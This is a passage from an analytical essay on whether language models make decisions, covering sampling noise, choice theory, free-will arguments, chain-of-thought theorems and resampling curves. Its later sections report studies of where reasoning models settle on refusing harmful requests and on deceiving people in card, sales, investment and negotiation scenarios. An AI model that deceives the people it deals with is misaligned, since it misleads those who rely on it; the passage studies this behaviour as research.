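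Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, extended the method to texts whose noise was not recorded. Their algorithm draws noise values at random from those that would have produced each token in the text. They edited GPT-2 XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome, then used the inferred noise to regenerate 75 of its sentences about the Louvre in Paris. Of the new sentences, 54.6% mentioned Rome, and other details often changed too.

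Such replays depend on an assumption about how the sampler works. A sampler can also divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one per option, and pick the one where a random number lands. Suppose the stretches are, in order, "refuse" (20%), "refund" (30%) and "ask for a photo" (50%), and the number is 0.22, which gives a refund. If new evidence changes the probabilities to 25%, 60% and 15%, the same number gives a refusal, although the refund has become twice as likely. The Gumbel method rules out such reversals, because the original option can lose only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. But both samplers produce the same probabilities, so counting outcomes can't show which replay is right, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that replays with Gumbel noise always make the originally drawn token more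 likely, which favours the original wording.

The noise used in sampling does not depend on the request. The generator would produce the same numbers for a faulty kettle, a kettle the customer had dropped, and a story about a sea captain. A refund is more likely in the first case than in the second only because the scores differ between the two cases. The scores and the noise determine the outcome together, so it is misleading to claim that the sampler determines it. How much each contributes depends on how far apart the scores are. When two options have scores 1 apart, the noise causes the lower-scoring option to be chosen 27% of the time. When the scores are 7 apart, this happens less than once in a thousand times.

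### A formula shared with human choice

Psychologists and economists have long described human choices with probabilities, often using the same formula that a language model uses in its last step. R. Duncan Luce, in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), began by assuming that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available. If a person picks tea twice as often as coffee, they should still do so when juice is also available.

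The formula follows in two steps. Take any option r as a reference and define the strength of option i as vᵢ = P(i) / P(r). Then P(i) = vᵢ × P(r), and because the probabilities add up to 1, P(r) must be 1 / Σⱼ vⱼ. Therefore

P(i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ

Setting vᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) gives the softmax. Suppose "yes" has a score of 2 and "no" has a score of 1, at temperature 1. Adding a third option with a score of 1 lowers the probability of "yes" from 73% to 58%, but "yes" remains 2.7 times as likely as "no". For a language model, the rule holds exactly only when the text is fixed, as when top-*k* sampling drops some tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Mentioning a new option in the prompt can change every score, and so can change the odds between "yes" and "no".

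The version with noise also has a counterpart in psychology. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that each option produces a fluctuating impression and that a person picks whichever is strongest at that moment. Thurstone used normally distributed fluctuations, but Ravfogel and colleagues cite a later theorem that, with three or more options, independent fluctuations from the same distribution lead to the softmax only if that distribution is Gumbel.

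If any element of chance ruled out a decision, people who choose in the way Luce or Thurstone describe would not make decisions either, which is a good reason to doubt that chance rules out a decision. But the shared formula is not evidence that people and language models choose in the same way, since a roulette wheel with 61 slots marked "yes" and 39 marked "no" also obeys Luce's rule. The noise can also mean different things. In economics, it often stands for influences the researcher cannot observe, such as a shopper's mood, and the shopper may have had a definite reason for every purchase. In a language model, it comes from a random number generator that has no connection with the question.

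### Replaying the same moment

The best-known case against undetermined choices is the rollback argument, which Peter van Inwagen presented in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). In his thought experiment, Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature determines which she will do. She tells the truth. God then returns the universe a thousand times to its exact state one minute before her choice, and she tells the truth in about half of the replays. Van Inwagen argues that anyone watching would become convinced that the next result is a matter of chance. He concludes that the original choice was also a matter of chance, because it was just like the replays.

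Researchers can replay a language model in almost the same way by resampling. About 610 of a thousand new continuations of the kettle prompt would end in a refund. Each run uses new random numbers, so resampling doesn't restore everything, as the replays of Alice do. If the random number generator were restored too, every run would come out the same. Still, part of van Inwagen's worry remains, because nothing about the kettle, the policy or the network explains why one run ended in "yes" and another in "no".

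Van Inwagen's argument is about free will, so it doesn't establish that sampling rules out a decision. In every replay, Alice considers both options and makes up her mind. Even if chance takes away her control over which option she chooses, she still makes a decision.

Philosophers who defend undetermined choices have several replies. Lara Buchak argues in *Free Acts and Chance* (2013) that the replays need not settle down to a stable proportion, because a free act may have no fixed probability. This reply doesn't apply to a language model, because the softmax computes the model's probabilities explicitly.

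Robert Kane's *Responsibility, Luck, and Chance* (1999) describes a man who swings his arm down on a glass table to break it, though randomness in his nerves leaves it undetermined whether he will succeed. If the table breaks, he can't blame chance, since he did what he was trying to do. Suppose a model's reasoning trace argues for a refund, and the model then has a 95% chance of granting it and a 5% chance of refusing. Granting the refund resembles breaking the table, while refusing it looks more like a slip of the tongue. Kane's example doesn't help show that a 50% draw is a decision, unless something in the model also counts as trying for both outcomes.

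Mark Balaguer, in *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), considers cases in which a person's reasons are evenly balanced and they just choose. He argues that the choice is theirs if nothing outside their conscious thinking selects the option. A language model does not meet this condition, at least if the sampler that selects its output lies outside the thing that is supposed to decide.

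In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett suggested that chance could instead affect which considerations occur to a person, who then evaluates them and decides based on the result. He offered this idea to defenders of undetermined choice, though he was not one of them. It fits the kettle case fairly well, since most of the variation there comes from whether the trace focuses on the defect or on the deadline. But the fit is incomplete because the model also samples every token of the evaluation.

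Some sceptics have the opposite complaint, that identifiable inputs such as the prompt drive what language models write. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, an unsigned manuscript, defends a view that goes back to Descartes, that human speech suits the situation without being either caused by it or random. On this view, language models fall short of human speech, and sampling would not bring them any closer, since it only adds noise to a process that the inputs drive. But this standard is much stricter than any of the notions of decision set out earlier, which allow decisions to have causes.

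### Whether hidden states can contain a choice

An argument from information theory avoids these disputes about chance. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, imagine a chatbot that claims to have chosen rock, paper or scissors but has not said which. If it really has chosen, they reason, its probabilities for the three words should already have collapsed onto one. They measure this with conditional mutual information,

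I(State; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | State, X)

where X is the text so far, State is the hidden states, Y is the output, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the text leaves the three words equally likely, H(Y | X) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the hidden states contained a choice of rock, an observer who could read them would have no uncertainty left, and the measure would be 1.58 bits. But the network computes its hidden states from the text alone, so they tell an observer who has the text nothing new about which word will come. The measure is therefore always 0, and Jahrens and Martinetz conclude that language models cannot make decisions in "feature space", meaning in their hidden states.

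The proof is correct, and it explains why the chatbot in twenty questions has no secret object that varies between games with the same text. But the measure detects hidden randomness, with or without deliberation, which is not what most people mean by deciding. A chess engine that uses no randomness also scores 0, although it compares thousands of moves. A program that stored a random number and used it to look up "rock" in a list would score 1.58 bits without comparing anything. Jahrens and Martinetz deliberately exclude determined choices, to separate thoughts from reflexes and fixed biases.

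Jahrens and Martinetz argue that the sampler's noise would not be a robust hidden choice, even though a stored seed determines the whole run in advance. Asking "what is your choice?" instead of "what did you choose?" could change the result. Keeping Gumbel noise fixed at each position would reduce the effect of small changes in wording, but the answer would depend on different noise if the user asked two turns later.

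They also argue that a network trained to predict text keeps its probabilities spread out because it has to account for everyone who might have written the text, some of whom chose rock and others paper. This fairly describes the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning does not train the network to match a population of writers. If only one answer earns the reward, the updates keep raising its probability. The spread can remain if several answers earn the same reward, as rock, paper and scissors would.

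A reasoning trace weakens the argument further. Jahrens and Martinetz concede that a written trace hidden from the user solves the problem, although it forces the model to put the choice into words. Their measure gives the same result if the trace counts as part of the state and X is only the prompt. In the kettle case, the uncertainty about the answer given the prompt is 0.96 bits. Knowing whether the trace focused on the defect or the deadline reduces it to 0.36 bits, so the trace adds about 0.6 bits of information about the answer beyond the prompt. Their result therefore applies to a choice that a model keeps entirely in its hidden states, and a reasoning model does not have to keep its choice there.

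### The likeliest action and the best one

Goldstein objects in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that an agent picks the action with the highest expected value, whereas a next-word predictor picks the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt. He shows that the most likely description can be of an action that doesn't have the highest expected value, even if the probabilities are perfectly consistent.

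Suppose a model assigns the following probabilities to the ways a text might rank a refund, a replacement and a voucher.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Refund, replacement, voucher | 40% |
| Replacement, voucher, refund | 20% |
| Voucher, refund, replacement | 20% |
| Voucher, replacement, refund | 20% |

Asked to choose between a refund and a replacement, the model gives the refund 60%, the total probability of the rankings that place it above the replacement. By the same calculation, it gives the replacement 60% against the voucher, and the voucher 60% against the refund. Its preferences are therefore circular under greedy decoding. Someone could charge it £1 each time to swap a refund for a voucher, the voucher for a replacement and the replacement for a refund. It would then have the refund it started with and have lost £3, which philosophers call a money pump. Sampling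 is worse, according to Goldstein, because the model can then give contradictory answers to the same question.

He constructs a similar trap with bets. Two events, A and B, cannot both happen. The model assigns a 40% chance to the correct probabilities being 30% for A and 40% for B, which makes "A or B" 70% likely. It assigns a 30% chance to each of two other estimates, 10% for A and 20% for B or the reverse, both of which make "A or B" 30% likely. Under greedy decoding, it answers 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". If it uses these answers to price bets that pay $100, it buys the first two for a total of $70 and sells the third for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so it is certain to lose $40. A sensible forecaster would average the estimates to get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

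The examples are sound, but they show more about rationality than about decisions. People sometimes have circular preferences too, and they still make decisions. Goldstein's argument that language models must have such preferences also depends on their probabilities staying spread out. He defends this by pointing out that training rewards accurate prediction of text and discourages extreme confidence. He mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback only in a footnote, where he calls it irrelevant, but that is hard to accept for a reasoning model. When training rewards actions that work, a token's probability no longer measures only how likely a human text is to contain it, and the most likely action can become the one that earned the most reward. Reinforcement learning still does not guarantee consistency, especially for choices unlike those it rewarded.

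A reasoning trace also makes the most probable action more likely to be the best one. If the trace works out that a refund costs the shop £30 and a refusal £40 on average, then the most likely completion of "so the cheaper option is to" is "give a refund", which is the better action. The network is still predicting the next token, but its prediction now depends on a comparison of values. Experiments would be needed to show whether that comparison drives the answer, and Goldstein does not report any.

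Goldstein allows that a model can be consistent within a single conversation, where it can read its earlier answers and fit the next one to them. His traps work when each question starts a new conversation. The kettle shop starts a new conversation for each request, so a customer who is refused a refund can send the request again. If each attempt has a 61% chance of success, the chance of at least one refund in three attempts is 1 − 0.39³, or about 94%. Each run could contain a well-reasoned decision, but the shop would still have no consistent refund policy.

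## What the intermediate text contributes to the answer

In the kettle case, the network could answer yes or no without writing anything first. If it works out the answer while reading the prompt, the trace only accompanies an existing result. The network can't solve some problems this way, because it has a fixed number of layers.

### Why a single pass can fall short

While the network reads a prompt, each hidden state can use only results from the layer below, so a long enough calculation in which every step needs the previous result will run out of layers. When the network writes a token, a result that took every layer to compute becomes part of the input, and the next step can start from it at the first layer. A longer prompt does not have this effect, because it adds positions that the network processes in parallel but no layers.

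Suppose a ball is under the cup at position 2 in a row of five, and three shuffles move the cups as follows:

- First shuffle: 1→3, 2→5, 3→1, 4→2, 5→4
- Second shuffle: 1→2, 2→4, 3→5, 4→1, 5→3
- Third shuffle: 1→4, 2→1, 3→2, 4→5, 5→3

The ball moves from position 2 to 5, then to 3, then back to 2. A model that writes "5, 3, 2" has to look up only one number per step, however many shuffles there are.

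A network that writes no intermediate text can merge the first two shuffles before locating the ball (together they move whatever is in position 2 to position 3), merge the next two at the same time, and then merge the results. Each round halves the number of shuffles, so 8 shuffles take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the number of layers is fixed.

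Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small networks on a version of this problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. Only networks that wrote down the running result solved the problem well. The researchers also trained networks to predict the running results without letting them read their predictions back. These networks did worse than those that wrote the results down, so the extra information in training can't explain the whole benefit of writing.

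### The theorems and their assumptions

Computer scientists describe this limit using circuits of connected logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their size grows only polynomially with the input length n, for example in proportion to n² or n³. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what written steps add for transformers, the layered attention networks that language models use.

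| Written steps | What the network can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, including the shuffles, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

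Their proof uses written tokens to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token records one step of the machine, and the network reconstructs the machine's current state from the tokens so far. Li and colleagues use a similar construction for circuits, in which each token records the output of one gate.

Li and colleagues also explain why a very short trace adds so little. Ten tokens with two possible values each allow only 1,024 traces, so a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. With a thousand such tokens, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible traces, too many for any circuit to check.

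These results assume that the numbers inside the network have at most about log n digits. To show that written steps are enough, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens, and two small changes to the standard design. The limits hold without those changes, but applying them to the shuffles depends on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that this problem lies outside TC⁰. For numbers with a fixed number of digits, Li and colleagues obtain a stricter limit that does not need the conjecture. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

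Written steps are enough only in the sense that some set of weights can solve the task with them, and training may not find those weights. Networks that write no intermediate steps are limited however developers train them, but only when the input is long enough. None of these theorems gives the number of shuffles at which a particular commercial model fails, and that number could be very large if the model uses the merging shortcut.

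The theorems are also consistent with a network that fails on only a few inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied the highest accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on average. If the same conjecture holds, that accuracy is no better than chance for a version of the shuffling problem. The researchers also trained four-layer networks to write the running result on lists of up to 128 items. The networks solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the running results before the answer.

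When He and colleagues erased the reasoning traces of open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the models' accuracy on contest mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a trace did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the trace. The final answer apparently depends on results stated within sentences, not on the order of the argument. But the researchers shuffled the sentences after the model had finished writing, so the order may have mattered while it was working. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, and part of the loss may come from putting the models in a situation they rarely met in training.

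### A settled outcome without an answer

If the list of shuffles is long enough, the hidden states computed from the prompt cannot contain the ball's final position, so the answer cannot be fixed inside the network before the model generates the trace.

If a model solves the problem in 99 runs out of 100, the probability of the correct answer is 99% before the model writes anything. But, like the chess engine before its search, the model hasn't yet worked out what that answer is. A high outcome probability at the start is therefore poor evidence that the trace is post-hoc reasoning, meaning text written after something else has determined the answer.

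The theorems have little bearing on the kettle case, because weighing a defect against a five-day delay takes few dependent steps and a single pass can probably manage it. Only experiments can show whether the trace contributes to choices like this one. It could carry intermediate results, as the numbers in the cup example do. It could also give the network more computation, whatever the words are. Or it could contain reasons, such as the policy's flexibility for defects, that affect what the model writes next.

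### Results that are ready before the text

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) looked for intermediate results in problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They gave the models three solved examples to make them write out the steps in a fixed format. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to predict the values of A and B at each layer and token position.

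In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe read B with 99.7% accuracy before the trace began, but A with only 54.7%. That is still well above what guessing among ten digits would usually achieve, so the network already encoded some information about A. The accuracy for A passed 90% only after the model had written that B was 5. In problems with three dependent steps, the probe's accuracy for the final answer before the trace was 25.1%. Eight other open-weight models showed broadly the same pattern.

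A probe can also find a value that the model does not need. When Kudo and colleagues added an irrelevant equation, a probe could read its result before the trace 99.1% of the time. To test whether the early value of B mattered, they copied hidden states from a problem in which B was, say, 5 into one in which it was 6. The model then wrote its trace for the copied value and gave the matching answer in all 2,000 cases. But when they forced the model to continue from a trace that used the original value, the answer always matched the trace.

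This suggests that the early result affects the answer through the text the model writes. However, the test was one-sided because the forced trace ended with something like "A = 1 + 6, A =", leaving only one addition to do. The models also solved artificial arithmetic problems in a prescribed format, whereas reasoning models develop their own traces through reinforcement learning.

### Computation without content

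Researchers can separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of the trace's content by replacing the trace with filler, such as a row of dots. In 2023, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a network could learn to use it. The network, which had 34 million parameters, received a list of digit pairs and had to report whether any three pairs had first digits that add up to a multiple of 10 and second digits that do too. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three pairs meet this condition, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

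With dots between the list and the answer, the network reached 100% accuracy, while networks without dots failed on the harder lists. Pfau and colleagues describe how each dot's hidden state can hold the sum of a different two pairs from the list, and how the next layer can look for a third pair that completes the sum. None of these additions depends on the result of another, so no intermediate result has to be written out. The network learned this method only from training examples that broke the problem down in the same parallel way. A transformer with dots also stays inside TC⁰ if the number of dots grows only polynomially, so dots cannot replace the written steps in a long enough series of shuffles.

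*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that much larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. The models solved short chains of equations. For example, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, they had to find 3da − 79, which is 164. Filler raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, went from 31% to 46% with its usual trace suppressed. But one large Qwen model gained nothing from filler on addition problems. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the network could not yet work on the question.

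Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values from the hidden states at the dots. When the model wrote its reasoning in words, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared from lower to higher layers, in the same order as in a single pass without filler. The dots therefore seem to give a single pass more room rather than work like a series of written steps. When the researchers replaced the cached results at the dots with those from another problem, the answer changed in 34.7% of cases. It became the other problem's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changes came from disrupting the calculation rather than replacing its result.

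Filler supplied by a researcher also involves no random draws. Every run reaches the answer with the same text and hidden states, so the outcome probability cannot change during the filler. The network may compute a great deal over the filler, but the runs diverge only when the sampler draws the answer.

### Traces that do not fit the problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a trace has to make sense to be useful. They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A network trained only on mazes and their solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes. A second network, also trained on traces of a standard search algorithm, which list the squares it examined, solved 79.9%. For a third network, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each one described the search of an unrelated maze.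 This network solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it wrote was valid for the maze it was solving.

Reinforcement learning on correct solutions then raised the third network's score to 99.5%, but it still produced no valid traces. Even the network trained on the right traces often wrote invalid ones. On test mazes harder than those in training, only 51.8% of its correct solutions in the hardest group came with a valid trace.

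The result is strong evidence that a trace can help even when it does not mean what a reader would think it means, but it does not show what the irrelevant trace contributed. The network may have used the trace as filler or as a code of its own, or the benefit may have come mostly from training on thousands of extra tokens per maze. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to change the trained network's trace and see whether the solution changes. The solution is also a long list of moves, so the network can keep computing while writing it.

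*Position* (2025) objects to treating intermediate tokens as human-like thoughts and criticises the assumption that a correct trace and a correct solution must occur together. The maze results support that objection, but they do not show that the content of traces generally has no effect on the answer. In Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the answer followed the content of a forced trace every time.

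### Acting before explaining

If a model's stated reasons contribute to its choice, they have to come before it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, reversed this order in models that drive cars and control robots. In one task, a model saw a camera image from an underground car park and chose a direction, for example turning right to follow an exit sign. Some models wrote an analysis before giving the direction ("think, then act"), and others wrote it afterwards ("decide, then explain"). The study scored the models' choices by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%.

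| Training and test condition | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No trace | 73.49 |
| Think, then act | 72.14 |
| Decide, then explain | 74.50 |
| Trained on both orders, thinking first | 71.71 |
| Trained on both orders, deciding first | 74.04 |
| Think, then act, with an unrelated trace substituted | 11.84 |
| Think, then act, with directions in the trace randomly reversed | 16.80 |

The models in the second and third rows were trained separately, so the gap between them might not be due to the order at test time. The model trained on both orders allows a better comparison, because the same weights scored 2.3 points higher when the direction came first. Two general video models, with their weights unchanged, also scored one to four points higher when the prompt asked for the answer first.

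A reasoning trace sometimes improved performance. It raised the score of a weaker driving model from 63.73% to 68.89%. On a robot manipulation benchmark, the success rate was 62.0% without a trace, 67.1% when the model reasoned before choosing an action, and 69.2% when it chose the action first and explained it afterward. An explanation written after the action cannot influence it, so the improvement from 62.0% to 69.2% must come from what the model learned in training.

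Lin and colleagues take the two collapses in the table as evidence that the trace controls the action when the trace comes first. But their sample trace ends by stating that "the navigation decision is to turn right", so the model has little to do except repeat it. The collapses therefore show that the action follows a direction already written in the trace, but not that it follows the reasons given for that direction. In such a run, the model selects the direction when writing it in the trace, before the official answer begins. In a second task, planning a path to a target, an unrelated trace raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

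The kettle shop could make the same change by asking for "yes" or "no" first and an explanation afterwards. The chance of a refund would then be the one the network gives without a trace, which may differ from 61%. An explanation written after the choice could still be accurate, but testing whether it gives the real reasons requires other methods.

### Reasoning without words

COCONUT and similar systems feed hidden states back into the network in place of words. Lin and colleagues describe a growing number of methods that compress, hide or partly replace written reasoning. A vector fed back to the first layer passes through all the layers again, just as a written token does. The argument by He and colleagues implies that a fixed number of such steps still amounts to a shallow circuit, so the number of steps has to grow with the problem.

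A sampled word takes the trace in one direction, such as "the kettle is faulty" or "the deadline has passed", while a vector can in principle carry both considerations forward, each with some weight. Producing the vector also involves no random draw. In the kettle case, about 73% of the variance in the answer came from which kind of trace the model wrote. If vectors replaced the trace, all the variance would come from the draw of "yes" or "no".

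As with the dots, the outcome probability would then be the same before the first vector step as after the last. Researchers could not use resampling to find when the outcome becomes settled, and they would have no sentences to read or edit. The worry that chance selects the reasons would disappear, since chance would select only the final word. The network might still compare the options along the way, as a chess engine does, but researchers would have to look for that comparison in the hidden states.

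## Where along the reasoning the outcome becomes settled

When a model reasons in words, every sentence it writes can change the chance of each final answer. Researchers track that chance by resampling. They keep the text up to the end of some sentence, let the model write many fresh continuations from there, and count how many end in each answer. Repeating this at one sentence after another gives an outcome-probability curve,

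pₖ = P(yes | prompt, first k sentences)

In the kettle case, the curve starts at p₀ = 0.61 and ends at 1 or 0 once the model has written its answer.

Each point on the curve is an estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 continuations, 7 with 50 and 5 with 100. Precision takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations from every sentence of a 144-sentence trace come to 14,400 runs. The curve depends on the sampler as well as the network, so the same text can give a different curve at a different temperature.

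### How much each sentence settles

The probability of "yes" at any point is an average over the sentences s that the model might write next:

pₖ = Σₛ P(s | text so far) × P(yes | text so far, s) = E[pₖ₊₁]

The expected value after the next sentence therefore equals the current one. If some possible next sentences would raise the chance of a refund, others must lower it. When the chance of a "yes" is 61%, it can't be expected to rise on average, because 61% is already the average over everything the model might go on to write.

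This gives a way to measure how much of the outcome each sentence settles. Write Δₖ for the change pₖ − pₖ₋₁. The expected change is zero whatever came before, so the product of two different changes averages to zero, and the squares simply add up:

E[(pₙ − p₀)²] = Σₖ E[Δₖ²]

The final value pₙ is 1 with probability p₀ and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore p₀(1 − p₀)² + (1 − p₀)p₀², which simplifies to p₀(1 − p₀). The expected squared changes add up to this amount regardless of the trace's length.

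Suppose an outcome starts with a probability of 0.70, so the total uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The first sentence moves the probability to 0.95 or 0.45 with equal chance. Both are changes of 0.25, which squared is 0.0625, so the sentence accounts for about 30% of the total. At 0.95, only 0.0475 of uncertainty remains, but at 0.45 there is 0.2475, so the outcome is more uncertain than it was at the start. The same calculation gave the 73% figure for the two kinds of trace in the kettle case.

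The curve measures when the outcome becomes fixed, not why. It could be exactly the same for a trace in which the defect is weighed against the deadline and a trace that reads "heads, so I'll refund."

The rule about expected changes holds only when the model writes the text itself under the same sampling settings. It fails for traces that a researcher selected by their ending. A trace picked because it ended in "yes" must rise from p₀ to 1, so its upward trend only reflects how it was selected.

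### Refusing a request

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) studied whether models comply with harmful or borderline requests, and compared how open that outcome was before and after the reasoning trace. They collected 1,946 requests from five public test sets and added 500 borderline ones for this comparison. Four open-weight models each wrote five traces per request and five outputs per trace. One of the four, GPT-OSS-20B, also scored every output from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the standard deviation of these scores, averaged over requests.

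| Model | All outputs to a request | Outputs after the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halves the spread in the two R1-Distill models, small models trained to reason by imitating about 800,000 outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It removes nearly all of the spread in GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning.

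Part of this fall comes from the smaller number of outputs, because five outputs are more likely than 25 to agree by chance. If a model refused a request 10% of the time regardless of its trace, the measured spread would average about 0.28 over 25 outputs but only 0.17 over sets of five. The spread for Qwen3-8B falls by about the same proportion, so its fall is weak evidence on its own. Chance cannot explain the fall for GPT-OSS-20B or the results for some individual requests. For one request, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten outputs after each of the Llama model's five traces. Three traces led only to refusals and the other two only to full compliance.

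GPT-OSS-20B's low starting figure means that the outcome was nearly settled before the trace began for most requests, but as the paper points out, the model could still have made its decision during the trace.

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled ten continuations after each sentence of a reasoning trace to find where the outcome becomes settled. They used 32 requests for each of two models, choosing requests for which different traces led to different outcomes but each trace nearly determined its own outcome. In R1-Distill Llama-8B, the variation in outcomes among continuations fell sharply near the beginning of the trace, in many cases after the first sentence, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually.

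An average curve can look gradual even if every trace drops suddenly, as long as the drops come at different places. Plots of individual traces also show gradual changes in GPT-OSS-20B, but they cover only three requests. The two models differ in both size and training, so we can't conclude from the comparison that learning by imitation causes the outcome to settle early.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then had the Llama model continue from various opening sentences, 15 times each. Two openings that restated one request in almost the same words led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill Qwen-7B, which had learned from the same teacher model.

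### Jumps, and traces without them

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied deception on a much larger scale, with about 100,000 traces from four open-weight models. They built five situations in which misleading someone pays off: a bluffing card game, guiding a person through a maze, giving investment advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. Nobody told the models to deceive. Software labelled each outcome from the facts of the situation, for example by checking whether the cards on the table matched the player's claim. The labels do not require any intention to mislead, so in the maze any recommended move off the shortest paths counts as deceptive, even if it was an honest mistake.

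Merrill and Srivastava kept two traces from the same starting situation, one ending in deception and one in honesty, so both outcomes were possible. They estimated the probability of deception with 50 continuations at each of about 15 sentences per trace, using a search that concentrated on where the probability changed most steeply. They counted a change of more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next as a jump, towards deception if the probability rose and towards honesty if it fell. This threshold is about three standard errors, so chance alone would rarely produce a jump at any given sentence.

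| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump | Average position | Honest traces with a jump | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

Each position is how far through the trace the first jump came, and traces without a jump are excluded. In three of the four models, most deceptive traces had no jump, so the positions don't show that these models typically settle on deception about 60% of the way through.

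A deceptive trace can lack a jump for two reasons. The probability of deception may climb in small steps, for instance from 0.40 to 1 in four steps of 0.15, or it may have been high from the start. If it starts at 0.80, it has only 0.20 left to climb in a deceptive trace and can't jump by 0.3 unless it falls first, whereas in an honest trace it has to fall by 0.80.

The second explanation would account for the large differences between deceptive and honest traces. When GPT-OSS-20B negotiated a job offer, 7.1% of its deceptive traces and 81.6% of its honest ones contained a jump. When R1-Distill Qwen-7B guided someone through a maze, 81.8% of its deceptive traces and 1.6% of its honest ones did. One would expect these differences if GPT-OSS-20B leaned towards deception from the start of the negotiation and the Qwen model leaned towards honesty from the start of the maze task. The share of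 traces with jumps is therefore weak evidence of how gradually a model reaches its outcome, unless one also knows where the curves began.

Merrill and Srivastava call the jumps "commitment junctures", but a jump does not necessarily make the outcome hard to change. A rise from 0.15 to 0.50 counts as a jump, even though the outcome is most uncertain at 0.50.

Still, people who read the traces often recognised the jumps. In one test, paid online workers read part of a deceptive trace and predicted what the model would do. When the text stopped just before the jump, the majority could not tell in 73.9% of cases. When the text included the jump sentence, that share fell to 21.3%, and the majority predicted deception in the other 78.7%. In another test, workers marked the earliest sentence at which the choice became clear. In about a third of responses, workers said it never did. When workers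 did choose a sentence, the majority agreed with the detected jump 96.8% of the time.

This agreement suggests that many jump sentences announce the choice, as "I'll approve the refund" would in the kettle case. When an announcement comes with a large jump, the alternative was still a real possibility just before it. If the earlier text, or the hidden states computed from it, had already fixed the outcome, nearly all continuations from that point would have ended the same way, and the probability could not have jumped.

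### Plans that settle a result before the model knows it

In mathematics, the sentences that most influence the final answer often do not contain the result. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten contest-style problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace per problem and generated 100 continuations at each sentence.

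To measure how a sentence affects the answer, they compared the answers that followed it with those that followed when the model wrote something else in its place. The replacement is often just a rewording, so they kept only replacements with a clearly different meaning. This comparison can also reveal effects that the simple curve misses. If the model almost always writes a certain sentence, that sentence hardly moves the curve even when the answer depends on it, but the few runs where the model wrote something different can show the dependence.

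The measure of importance is

D = Σₐ P(a | a different sentence) × log [P(a | a different sentence) / P(a | this sentence)]

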